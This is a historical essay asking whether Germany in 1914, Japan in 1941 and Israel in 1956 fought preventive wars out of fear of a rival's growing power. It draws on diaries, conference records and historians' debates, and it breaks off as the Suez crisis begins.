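The peace treaty signed at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in September 1905 left Japan free to act as it chose in Korea and gave it the lease of Port Arthur, the southern part of the Manchurian railway and half of Sakhalin. More than 80,000 Japanese had died in the war. The tsar refused to pay an indemnity, and President Theodore Roosevelt supported him. Steinberg sees this as an early step towards Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

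## Did Germany go to war in 1914 to stop the rise of Russia?

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later. Within another week Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Germany had no serious quarrel with Serbia, but Austria-Hungary was its only dependable ally. Russia backed Serbia and had an alliance with France.

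Russia had recovered quickly from its defeat by Japan. It planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and it was building railways across Russian-ruled Poland to bring troops to the German border faster.

These plans threatened Germany's strategy for a war on two fronts. The General Staff intended to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move the troops east by rail. Until then, a small force would hold the eastern border, which was possible only if Russia needed many weeks to assemble its army. If Russia could attack in strength while the Germans were still fighting in France, Germany would have to weaken its western attack or risk losing its eastern provinces.

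Russia could therefore ruin the plan by mobilizing a few weeks faster, even without overtaking Germany. Levy notes that German military leaders expected to be able to beat Russia for years to come if it fought alone, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. This forecast may have been too pessimistic. Russian armies entered East Prussia within three weeks of the outbreak of war, much earlier than the plan allowed for, but a smaller German force defeated them.

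### What the generals wanted

General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had wanted an early war since at least 8 December 1912. On that day Wilhelm II, the German emperor, called in Moltke and his senior admirals because Britain had warned that it would help France against a German attack. According to Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller's diary, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Moltke said that he considered a war inevitable, "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy's building programme, would have preferred to delay it by a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse because Germany's rivals could afford to arm faster.

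The year and a half's delay Tirpitz wanted would have ended in June 1914, and some historians have concluded that the men at the meeting postponed a war and then started it on schedule. In *Dress rehearsal in December*, the historian John Röhl writes that few documents on imperial Germany have caused as much stir or puzzlement as Müller's diary entry. Müller thought the meeting had "almost no results". He complained that Moltke wanted war soon but did not propose an ultimatum that would bring it about and put the blame on Russia or France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not there. The diary is therefore poor evidence that the government had adopted a plan, though it is a good record of what Moltke thought.

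Moltke tried again in the spring of 1914, when he urged the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, during a car journey to bring about a preventive war while Germany still had a reasonable chance of winning. A history from the Landeszentrale für politische Bildung Thüringen, a German state agency for civic education, dates the journey to 20 May. To keep up with Russia, Moltke also pressed the emperor to conscript every German fit to serve, Manfried Rauchensteiner writes in *The First World War*, his history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years.

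The account of the car journey comes from Jagow, who was not a neutral witness. *Gottlieb von Jagow und die Kriegsschuldfrage 1918 bis 1935* (Zilch, 2023) describes how he worked with the Foreign Office after the war, mostly behind the scenes, as it tried to refute the charge that Germany was to blame. Jagow had a personal interest in writing that he had refused Moltke's demand for war. But reporting the demand did not help the German case, since it showed the country's most senior soldier asking for a war of aggression. The demand also agrees with what Müller had written in 1912. Jagow's report of what Moltke said is therefore easier to believe than his report of his own reply.

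### Why Germany had not attacked earlier

Soldiers had proposed preventive war before. Mulligan (2014) finds in *Restraints on preventive war before 1914* that the great powers considered it several times between 1871 and 1913, and that civilian and military leaders rejected it each time. Germany was involved in three of the four episodes he examines.

In 1875 France was rebuilding its army after its defeat by Germany, and a Berlin newspaper asked whether war was in sight. Britain and Russia made clear that they would not stand by if Germany attacked, and Bismarck backed down. Between 1886 and 1888, German and Austrian staff officers demanded attacks on France and Russia. Bismarck refused. He argued that a statesman cannot see the cards that Providence holds, and so cannot know that a war will come if he does not start it. He also had an alternative to war, a secret treaty of neutrality that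 he signed with Russia in 1887.

Germany's best opportunity came in 1905. Russia had lost its war with Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have done little to help France. Germany was in a dispute with France over Morocco at the time, but it accepted an international conference instead of fighting. Good odds alone were therefore not enough to make Germany attack. Russia's weakness also made waiting seem less dangerous, and few people foresaw how fast it would recover. By 1914 Germany had much more reason to fear waiting, although its chances of winning had become worse.

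Germany's alternatives had also narrowed. It had let Bismarck's treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and Russia had then allied with France. Germany was now struggling to gain new allies or build up its own forces fast enough. Bethmann had hoped for years to reach an understanding with Britain. In April 1914 he thought colonial talks were going well, but that the British would do nothing to upset France.

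Even so, Chancellor Bethmann still held Bismarck's view in the early summer of 1914. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published 1969) quotes a letter in which he told the emperor that starting a war without a threat to Germany's honour or vital interests would be a sin, even if victory were certain. On 4 June 1914, less than four weeks before the assassination, he told the Bavarian envoy that Russia was becoming more dangerous. The army shared this fear, but Bethmann rejected the preventive strike it favoured because it would "topple several thrones".

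### The promise to Austria-Hungary

On 5 July Wilhelm promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and Bethmann confirmed the promise the next day. Historians call it the "blank cheque" because Germany would back Austria-Hungary whatever it decided to do. The promise reversed Bethmann's own policy, since he had urged Austria-Hungary to show restraint during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913.

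Jarausch finds no explanation in the official documents for the change. He relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, who sat with him at his country house in the evenings after the decision. In the entries for 7 and 8 July, Bethmann says that Germany's position will be untenable once the Polish railways are complete, and that the future belongs to Russia, "which grows and grows". He also fears that Austria-Hungary might turn to the Western powers if Germany holds it back again. He knew that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, but he thought doing nothing would be worse.

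The diary is a contested source. According to the Leo Baeck Institute's *Meine liebe Käthe*, Riezler's brother destroyed the pre-war volumes in the 1950s, and Riezler himself had probably later rewritten key entries for July 1914. The historian Fritz Fischer accused the diary's editor of selecting passages that flattered Germany. Sösemann (2016), in *Riezler, Kurt*, agrees that Riezler rewrote some entries but considers them important evidence of the chancellor's intentions. Historians can hardly do without them because Bethmann's own papers no longer exist, as Afflerbach points out.

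Other records support the view that Russia's growth influenced Germany's decision. Two General Staff studies, one on the Russian railways and one on Russia's growing power, reached Arthur Zimmermann, the deputy head of the Foreign Office, just before he first met the Austrian envoy sent to ask for help. On 6 July the Austrian ambassador reported that Bethmann thought the present moment better than a later one. The remark was about action against Serbia, and the ambassador, who wanted to encourage the war party in Vienna, may have sharpened it. In February 1918 Bethmann told a liberal politician that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". He recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. By then he had lost office and had good reason to put some of the responsibility on the generals. None of these records would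 be convincing alone, but together they are stronger evidence because they come from people with different interests.

Bethmann's fear of losing Austria-Hungary was partly a fear of Russia's rise. Germany would need its ally more as Russia grew stronger, much as Sparta needed Corinth against Athens. But Austria-Hungary was also weakening for internal reasons, and Germany might have wanted to rescue it even if Russia had not been growing stronger.

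The men who made the promise may not have expected a European war. General Plessen, the emperor's adjutant, wrote in his diary on 5 July that the prevailing opinion was that Russia would not intervene. The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Moltke that he doubted Austria-Hungary was serious about its forceful language, and that the chancellor, Bethmann, seemed to doubt it too. Bethmann also struck out a phrase promising support "in all circumstances" from the instructions to his ambassador in Vienna.

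### The wish for a local war

Bethmann wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia quickly, while Europe was still shocked by the murder, and present the other powers with an accomplished fact. Jarausch describes three outcomes Bethmann had in mind. He hoped for a local war, which would restore Austria-Hungary's prestige. It might also break up the Entente of France, Russia and Britain, if France and Britain failed to support Russia. He was willing to risk a continental war against Russia and France, which the General Staff thought Germany had a good chance of winning. He dreaded a world war with Britain on the other side.

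The forecast about 1917 supported this gamble in two ways. Russia was not ready and so might stay out, and if it did fight, Germany would be better off than in a war a few years later. Jagow made both points in a private letter of 18 July to Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came. It is hard to tell whether the German government wanted war or was bluffing, because the expectation that Russia would soon be stronger was a reason to do either.

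Austria-Hungary moved much too slowly for the plan to work. Its leaders disagreed about going to war, waited for the Hungarian harvest, and did not deliver their ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July. By 27 July Britain was warning that it could not stay out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Russia.

Wilhelm lost his enthusiasm for war on 28 July, when he read Serbia's conciliatory reply. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then negotiate. Bethmann passed the idea on to Vienna, but at about the same time he forwarded a British offer of mediation without endorsing it. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on the 28th.

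### Waiting for Russia to mobilise

On 29 July, as Russia began a partial mobilisation, the German generals pressed Bethmann to mobilise too. He refused, arguing that Britain would stay out only if Russia moved first. He was also thinking of the Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, who might oppose an aggressive war but would probably support a defensive one. He negotiated secretly with one of their deputies, who assured him that the party was not planning strikes or sabotage. Bethmann told the emperor that Russia must "ruthlessly be put into the wrong".

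Levy uses this delay as an example of a state wanting a preventive war but preferring that its rival appear to start it. Waiting was a military disadvantage because the attack on France depended on speed, but Bethmann was willing to accept that to try to keep Britain neutral and Germans united. However, he would also have waited if he still hoped that Russia would hold back, so the delay alone does not show that he wanted war.

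Later that day Bethmann tried to buy British neutrality by promising not to annex any French territory in Europe. He refused to promise the same for France's colonies, and the British were appalled. During the night he began to press Vienna seriously to accept mediation, and he continued the next day. Moltke meanwhile sent his Austrian counterpart an unauthorised telegram encouraging him to go ahead. Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, asked who was governing in Berlin, "Moltke or Bethmann?"

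German leaders' reasoning changed on 31 July, when they learned that Russia had ordered general mobilisation. According to Riezler's diary, Bethmann had already said that if Russia mobilised, Germany would have to strike at once or lose any chance of winning. This is closer to the reasoning behind a preemptive attack, which helps to explain why Reiter could count the First World War among his three preemptive wars. Long-term fear of Russia had led Germany to take the risk at the start of July, but the crisis became a war at the end of the month because Germany feared losing a few days.

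### Did German leaders want the wider war?

Fischer's *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, argued that Germany's leaders were mainly responsible for the war and that it arose from their ambition to make the country a world power. If he is right, fear of Russia may explain little more than the timing of the war. But his best-known evidence of German ambition is a programme of annexations that Bethmann approved in September 1914. Governments often enlarge their aims once they are fighting, so the programme is weak evidence of why Germany risked war in July.

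The political scientist Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), also argues that German leaders deliberately brought about the war, but says they did so because they feared Russia's rise. He argues that Bethmann's manoeuvres in the last days of July were meant to make Russia look guilty, and that Bethmann's late appeals to Vienna were not a real attempt to keep the peace. Bethmann's lukewarm handling of the mediation proposals fits this view, as does his instruction to Vienna that responsibility for a wider war must fall on Russia in all circumstances.

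Jarausch thinks that Bethmann preferred a local war and lost control of the crisis. He points out that Germany had made no diplomatic preparations for fighting France, Russia and Britain together, which would be strange if its leaders had been aiming for such a war. He calls their state of mind defensive but their methods offensive. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, finds that German leaders knowingly risked war to improve Germany's deteriorating position, and that some military leaders wanted war for its own sake.

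In *Was the First World War a preventive war?* (2014), John Vasquez doubts that the preventive label fits at all. The war grew out of a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia; Germany's leaders did not simply choose a date and attack Russia. Both Wilhelm and Bethmann tried to limit the war when it began to spread, but leaders who had decided on a war to stop Russia should have welcomed its spread.

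Bethmann's retreat is still compatible with a preventive motive. In the two-period model, British intervention would have lowered Germany's chance of winning now and increased its losses from the war. Bethmann could therefore have accepted a war with Russia and France on 6 July and recoiled from one that also included Britain on 29 July, even if he was as afraid of Russia as before. The evidence shows that he did not want war under all circumstances, but it is less informative about whether he would have welcomed a war he thought Germany could win.

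Moltke fits Copeland's account better than Bethmann does. He had asked for a preventive war twice before the crisis, and he worked against the chancellor's attempt to end it. But Moltke could not start a war alone, and the men who had that power had turned him down as recently as May and June, so fear of Russia had not been enough by itself. The assassination gave Germany a cause that other countries might accept, an ally that was ready to fight, and a reason to think it would lose that ally if it refused to help. Without the fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917, Bethmann might still have backed Austria-Hungary out of loyalty, but he would have had much less reason to risk a continental war.

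### Why did Russia not wait?

If Russia was growing stronger with time, its leaders should have avoided a war until 1917. They could have let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, finished their railways, and dealt with the consequences from a stronger position. But Bobroff argues in *War accepted but unsought* (2014) that their response turned a local Balkan war into a continental one. Levy complained in 2011 that studies of preventive war usually neglect the rising state. In *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), he and Mulligan examined why Russia did not wait.

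They answer that Russia was gaining on Germany in soldiers and railways but felt itself to be declining in other respects. If it abandoned Serbia, it stood to lose its influence in the Balkans and perhaps the confidence of France, without which it would face Germany alone. Russia might not be able to reverse these losses later, even with a larger army. A model with only two states and one kind of power leaves them out.

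Russian ministers were also less sure of their country's future strength than the German General Staff was. The finance minister, Peter Bark, described in his memoirs the meeting on 24 July at which they discussed the Austrian ultimatum. Alexander Krivoshein, the influential minister of agriculture, admitted that Russia had not finished rearming and doubted that it would ever match Germany and Austria-Hungary in modern equipment. He still favoured a firm stand, because earlier caution had failed to satisfy the two powers. If Bark's account is accurate, Krivoshein thought Russia had less to gain from waiting than German leaders assumed.

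The Russians had backed down before, most notably in 1909, when Germany forced them to accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Bethmann wrote in 1915 that the risk in Germany's policy had grown each time Germany repeated it. Another retreat would have given Russia time, but it might have invited another demand.

The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders, according to a review forum in H-Diplo/ISSF. He concludes that a preventive motive would not make Germany mainly responsible if its rivals had one too. *July 1914 revisited and revised* (Williamson, 2014) likewise describes how the old consensus that Germany bore full responsibility has eroded. Russia's behaviour matters for assigning blame but matters less for explaining German motives, since German leaders could fear Russia's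 growth whether or not the Russians felt secure.

A bargain between Germany and Russia was at least conceivable. According to Riezler's diary, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, supposedly told a German banker that he would drop France if Germany dropped Austria-Hungary. The story is third-hand, and Bethmann quickly gave up the idea. He thought that without Austria-Hungary, Germany would be lost if Russia turned the South Slavs loose. Germany would have had to give up its last important ally at once in return for a promise that Russia could break later, when it was stronger.

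## Why did Japan attack a far stronger United States in 1941?

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, while other Japanese forces began to invade the Philippines and British Malaya. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), and Japan had no way of reaching American factories. Its leaders knew this. On 6 September Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, had told a conference attended by the emperor that Japan could neither subdue the enemy by invasion nor break its will to fight. In the same speech, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano*, he called a long war "what we least desire" but predicted one.

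Japan was weaker overall but not in the Pacific. Nagano put the ratio of American to Japanese naval strength at 10 to 7.5, but about 40 per cent of the American strength was in the Atlantic. Japan had ten aircraft carriers in the Pacific to America's three. Its leaders did not expect this advantage to last.

### Ships and oil

In July 1940 the US Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which provided for a 70 per cent increase in naval tonnage, including 18 aircraft carriers. As a result, Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American tonnage in 1941 to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a postwar Japanese account, describes the last two figures as the most optimistic view. The United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, and Japan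 had less than 320,000. The planners were right about the trend. During the war the United States built 8,812 naval vessels and Japan built 589.

Oil was more urgent. Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, and these deliveries stopped in the summer of 1941. Record puts the remaining stock at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption. On 30 October Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the government's Planning Board, gave his colleagues an oil forecast for a war beginning in December, assuming that Japan would quickly capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. His figures appear in another postwar Japanese account, *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, and the consumption column below is calculated from the other columns.

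| Year of war | Stock at start (million tons) | New supply | Implied consumption | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.4 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.3 | 4.75 | 0.7 |

In the first year Japan would burn about 560,000 tons a month, and by the end of the second it would have roughly eleven days' supply left. Suzuki also considered waiting until March 1942. Because Japan would keep using oil during the three- or four-month delay, it would then run out in the middle of the second year of war instead of just lasting through it.

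Officials disagreed about how long the oil would last without a war. Suzuki said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November General Tojo Hideki, by then prime minister, said that the military would have no oil left in two years. On either estimate, Japan would lose the ability to fight long before the American building programme was complete.

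### How the embargo created a deadline

Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and in September 1940 it allied itself with Germany and Italy. The United States had responded by restricting trade. It ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, banned exports of aviation fuel and some scrap metal that July, and later added all scrap iron, steel and copper. Japan wanted supplies that the Americans did not control, so it tried to buy more oil from the Dutch East Indies, but the talks collapsed in June 1941.

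On 2 July an imperial conference decided to occupy southern French Indochina, from which Japan could threaten the Dutch and British colonies. The conference resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and America. President Franklin Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets, so Japan needed American permission to spend its dollars.

Roosevelt did not intend to cut off all oil to Japan. He had predicted since October 1940 that a full cutoff would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and he wanted restrictions that he could tighten now and then. But the officials who handled the permits, among them Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every Japanese request. Acheson later recalled a feeling that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. When Roosevelt discovered in August 1941 that the oil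 had stopped, he let the decision stand, for reasons that remain unclear.

The embargo seems not to have been a complete surprise to the Japanese government, although *Shift of Emphasis* calls it one. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a companion account, reports that Japanese leaders had put the chance of an economic break at fifty-fifty or less. Even at those odds, they were taking a serious risk over Indochina.

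The embargo changed the war Japan's planners were preparing for. During the first half of 1941 they thought of Britain as the main enemy, and in March the naval staff had only a very rough study of a total war against Britain and America together. The Two-Ocean Navy Act had passed eight months earlier, so the prospect of naval decline had not by itself led them to plan such a war in earnest. They made some preparations before the asset freeze that led to the embargo. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the fleet commander, had begun work on a raid on Pearl Harbor in January, and in mid-July the navy minister insisted that Japan complete its arrangements for a war with both powers. But the army and navy agreed on a joint strategy only in mid-August, about three weeks after the freeze.

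Before the two services reached that agreement, Nagano had argued for avoiding war. *Japan's Decision for War*, by the American military historian Morton, reports that Nagano responded to the freeze by telling the emperor that the fleet had oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. Nagano advised giving up the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States.

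### From September to December

By 6 September Nagano was arguing that Japan should fight soon if diplomacy failed. He told the imperial conference that Japan's oil was dwindling "day by day" and that American preparations would be hard to oppose by the second half of 1942. The conference decided to keep negotiating while preparing for war. If the talks had no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war", in the translation titled *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

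Among its minimum demands, Japan wanted the United States and Britain to stop aiding China, restore trade with Japan, and promise not to strengthen their bases in the Far East. The last demand would have directly slowed the shift in power. In return, Japan offered not to advance from Indochina except into China, and to leave Indochina once there was peace in the Far East.

Prime Minister Konoye Fumimaro had hoped to settle matters in a personal meeting with Roosevelt, but the Americans wanted agreement on the main issues first. On 12 October he told his senior ministers that he preferred diplomacy and could not take responsibility for a war. Tojo, then war minister, replied that Konoye had accepted the September deadline. Of the two men, only Tojo had taken that decision from the start as a commitment to fight. The navy minister left the choice to Konoye. Accounts differ on what the foreign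 minister, Toyoda Teijiro, said. According to the chief cabinet secretary's minutes, he said he could not be confident of success, but in a record described by JACAR, a Japanese government archive, he said there was room for agreement.

The obstacle was Japan's troops in China. Two days later Konoye urged Tojo to "give in for a time" on withdrawing them, to save Japan from a war with America. Tojo refused, the cabinet resigned, and Tojo became prime minister on 18 October. The emperor told him to reconsider everything without regard to the September decision.

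Tojo's government spent a week reviewing its options, which included making do with synthetic oil and accepting the American terms in full. Suzuki reported that Japan could not make enough synthetic fuel in time. The government then considered whether to negotiate and endure whatever followed, fight at once, or negotiate until a deadline and then fight. It chose the last.

The new navy minister, Shimada Shigetaro, warned on 1 November that he could not be confident of victory if the war reached a third year. But he also thought it dangerous to rely on talks, because if they failed, Japan would have to fight from a worse position. At the imperial conference on 5 November, the army chief, Sugiyama Hajime, made the fullest case for preventive war, arguing that Japan could not keep up with American arms production and that its enemies were reinforcing. By his count, the garrison in Malaya had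 grown eightfold since the outbreak of war in Europe, and the one in the Philippines fourfold. Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did not act. The conference gave the diplomats until the end of November.

On 20 November Japan made its last proposal, a partial settlement. It would advance no further and could move its troops out of southern Indochina, and America would resume oil sales and stop hindering Japan's efforts to settle the war in China. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, thought accepting this would be close to surrender, but he considered a temporary truce. His military advisers wanted one to gain time to finish their defences in the Philippines. The Japanese did not know this, but they were right to fear that any pause would help the other side. China protested, with British support, and Hull dropped the idea. On 26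 November he gave Japan's ambassadors a proposal that called for withdrawal from China and Indochina. The carriers bound for Hawaii sailed at about the same time, with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

On 1 December a final imperial conference approved the war, and the emperor said nothing. Hara Yoshimichi, the president of the Privy Council, consented because he saw no alternative. He had no doubt that Japan would win the first phase, but expected a long war to be extremely difficult.

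### What the leaders thought victory could mean

Japan planned to seize south-east Asia and its oil, fortify a ring of Pacific islands, and inflict such heavy losses on the American counter-attack that Washington would negotiate. No one in the government planned to conquer the United States. A plan that the leaders approved in mid-November also relied on Germany and Italy to defeat Britain, which was supposed to discourage the Americans from fighting on. Japan might then offer the Americans tin and rubber and discuss the future of the Philippines. *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War* concludes that Japan never had a complete war plan, and that the short November plan came closest to one.

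Japan's hopes for ending the war depended largely on events outside its control. A briefing paper for the September conference admitted that an American surrender was almost impossible to expect, so Japan would have to hope for a change in American public opinion or the fall of Britain. Many officers also believed that Americans were too divided and too comfortable to bear a long war. Yamamoto, who knew the United States well, disagreed. In 1940 he had promised Konoye that he could "run wild" for six months or a year, but said he had no confidence in the second or third year. In the autumn of 1941 he still thought Japan should not start a war with so little chance of success.

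Japan might have been safer attacking only the Dutch and British colonies, since Roosevelt would have had trouble persuading Congress to fight for them. The Japanese army liked a plan that left the Philippines until last. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft there could cut the route to the oil, and that America would enter the war in any case.

### Three explanations of the gamble

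The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, rejects the idea that Japan's leaders were irrational. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives", war and submission, in which they compared the likely results and chose what they considered the lesser evil. The conference records support his account of the debate but are less clear on whether the choice followed from it. Suppose a negotiated peace that preserved the empire was worth 100 to Japan, and total defeat nothing. If war had a one-in-five chance of achieving that peace, it made sense only if submission was worth less than 20. Sagan's reading therefore holds only if Japan's leaders thought giving up China would be almost as bad as losing a war to the United States.

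Some Japanese leaders did speak of war as a matter of honour. Nagano said in September that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender without a struggle, because surrender would ruin the nation spiritually as well. Jeffrey Record therefore gives pride as much weight as economic fear. But the leaders also spent months counting oil and ships, which they would have had little reason to do if honour had been enough.

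Copeland, who also sees the First World War as a product of fear of decline, emphasises economics. In Levy's summary, he traces Japan's decision to the trade barriers of the Depression, which threatened to cut it off from the resources it needed. On this view, the embargo made an older fear acute. That fits Japan's long search for self-sufficiency, but the search was also a policy of conquest. A programme the government adopted in 1936 already called for a firm position in China and expansion into south-east Asia.

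The third explanation, a psychological one, is that leaders facing losses tend to take larger risks. Levy, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro, considers Japan in 1941 a good example. Whether leaders see an outcome as a loss depends on what they compare it with. Hara told the December conference that another concession would wipe out what Japan had won in its war with China in 1894. He treated the gains from nearly half a century of expansion as already Japan's, so a return to the borders of 1936 looked to him like a catastrophe.

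Sagan's and Taliaferro's explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict a reluctant choice between bad options. But loss aversion better explains why leaders who doubted they could win still preferred a small chance of keeping everything to a certain but limited loss.

In the two-period model, a declining state as weak as Japan fights only if its rival offers too little. Like Russia in 1904, the United States saw little need to make a generous offer, because many of its officials did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

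### Could Japan have withdrawn from China?

The strongest argument against calling the war preventive is that Japan had created the threat itself. The war in China was using up Japan's oil, had provoked the sanctions and had killed 180,000 Japanese soldiers. Japan could probably have recovered its trade without a fight by leaving China, because Roosevelt wanted to concentrate on Germany. The historian Sarah Paine says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, in Western eyes, a country so overextended would need to reduce its aims or find a less risky strategy.

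Japan's leaders gave two main reasons for attacking. Tojo told the December conference that the American terms would deprive Japan of its authority and endanger its existence. Others feared the demands would not stop at China. Hara asked whether the Americans meant to include Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. The foreign minister was not sure but believed they did.

The commitment problem in the second answer was real. Even after a withdrawal, Japan would have depended on American oil, and no promise from Roosevelt could have stopped a later president from cutting it off again. But the same was true of most countries that imported oil, and few of them went to war over it. Japan's leaders found the danger intolerable because they meant to dominate East Asia against American opposition. Konoye was willing to give up part of that aim, at least for a time, but the army refused.

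Japan would probably not have attacked in December 1941 without the fear of decline. Nagano had wanted a settlement and Shimada doubted that Japan could win a long war, but both accepted war largely because they expected Japan to be weaker later. Japan's leaders could have avoided that decline by negotiating, however, if they had been willing to give up their empire in China.

The embargo shows that economic pressure can create a motive for preventive war, even when the government applying it wants to avoid war. It does not show that such pressure usually does so, and Japan had endured eighteen months of narrower American sanctions without going to war over them. The oil embargo was different because it cut off almost the entire supply of something Japan could not replace, left Japan with a stock that shrank every month, and came when Japan was strong enough locally to seize another source.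 The risk that American controls on AI chip exports would create such a motive depends on how closely they reproduce these conditions.

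## Did Egypt's arms deal of 1955 cause Israel's Sinai campaign?

On 27 September 1955 Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's leader, announced that he was buying a large quantity of Soviet-bloc weapons from Czechoslovakia. Thirteen months later, on 29 October 1956, Israel invaded the Sinai Peninsula, the Egyptian desert between Israel and the Suez Canal. Israel may have had a deadline for attacking, as Japan did in 1941 because its stock of oil was shrinking. Israel's deadline would have been the date by which Egypt could use its new aircraft and tanks.

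Egypt and Israel had been enemies since the war of 1948, in which the new Israeli state defeated Egypt and other Arab countries. The two countries had an armistice but no peace treaty. Palestinian fighters raided Israel from Egyptian-held Gaza, and Israel struck back across the border. Egypt also barred Israeli ships from the Suez Canal and the Strait of Tiran, which leads to Israel's southern port of Eilat.

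### What Egypt was buying

Before the deal, Egypt had 32 British Centurion tanks and 37 British jets, according to Time's *EGYPT*. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Washington Allegations on Israel's Armed Strength Are Refuted* reported that the Centurion was already better than any tank Israel had, and that Britain still had to deliver another 32 to Egypt.

Outsiders could only guess at the size of the new order. Early reports mentioned 100 MiG fighters and hundreds of heavy tanks. A Belgian newspaper listed 200 MiG fighters, 50 bombers, 200 tanks and six submarines, according to JTA's *Egypt Receives 200 MIG Fighters, Fifty Bombers, Correspondent Reports*. In *Czechoslovak-Egyptian Relations at the Onset of the Cold War*, Taterová (2022) puts the contract's value at 398 million Czechoslovak crowns and notes that Czechoslovakia also agreed to send military instructors.

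American intelligence agencies assessed the deal that autumn in a secret estimate, *Probable Consequences of the Egyptian Arms Deal with the Soviet Bloc*, since published by the Office of the Historian. They expected Egypt to gain a marked advantage over Israel in the number and quality of its combat aircraft and to narrow Israel's lead in tanks. But they judged that even with large foreign training missions, Egyptian units would need at least a year after delivery to use most of the equipment effectively, so the danger to Israel would come in late 1956 at the earliest. Until then, they thought Israel was almost certain to win a war against the Arab states if the United States did not intervene. They saw a "very real danger" that Israel would start a preventive war, possibly within a few months.

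### A year of waiting

Lieutenant General Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, had wanted another war before the deal. Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, explains that Dayan thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had won in 1948. He wanted a "second round", preferably against Egypt because it was the strongest Arab state, to force the Arabs into a peace treaty that would give Israel more defensible borders. After Nasser's announcement, he persistently pressed for what he called a "preventive war", as Shlaim (1997) writes in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*.

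Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister until November 1955 and then foreign minister, disagreed. He believed that the Arab states would eventually accept Israel if it stayed strong and did not inflame the conflict. Dayan tried to provoke a war by making Israel's reprisals for border attacks harsher, but Sharett had enough support in the government to block him.

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's founding prime minister, returned to that office in November. He agreed with Dayan that Israel would have to fight again, but thought a war much riskier than Dayan did. That autumn Israel had been planning to seize the Strait of Tiran, knowing that this might lead to war. News of the arms deal halted the plan. Ben-Gurion told the government and the army that Israel would do nothing that could lead to war until it had a "counter arms deal".

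The arms deal at first made an Israeli attack less likely. A government driven only by fear of decline should have attacked that winter, when Egypt could not yet use its new weapons.

Israel first looked for other protection. The Western powers repeated to Sharett their 1950 promise to stop either side from attacking the other, according to Time's *The Middle East*. Israel wanted arms or a firmer guarantee, and American intelligence agencies had warned that if it got neither, it would probably conclude that war was its only option. But the State Department had been putting off Israel's arms requests for more than three years.

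France supplied the arms to Israel. It was fighting a rebellion in Algeria and believed Nasser was helping the rebels, so Dayan and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the defence ministry, could present Egypt as a common enemy. In June 1956 Sharett lost his post as foreign minister, and on 26 June Dayan and Peres signed a secret agreement with France. In return for modern weapons, Israel promised to help with intelligence and, if necessary, to attack Egyptian targets. The first shipment arrived on 24 July.

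### The agreement at Sèvres

Two days later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shares traded mainly in London and Paris. He was retaliating against the United States, which had withdrawn its funding for a dam at Aswan after he refused to give up the arms deal. Much of Britain's oil came through the canal, and Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, saw Nasser as another Hitler. Britain and France prepared to invade Egypt, but the United States opposed them and they lacked a pretext.

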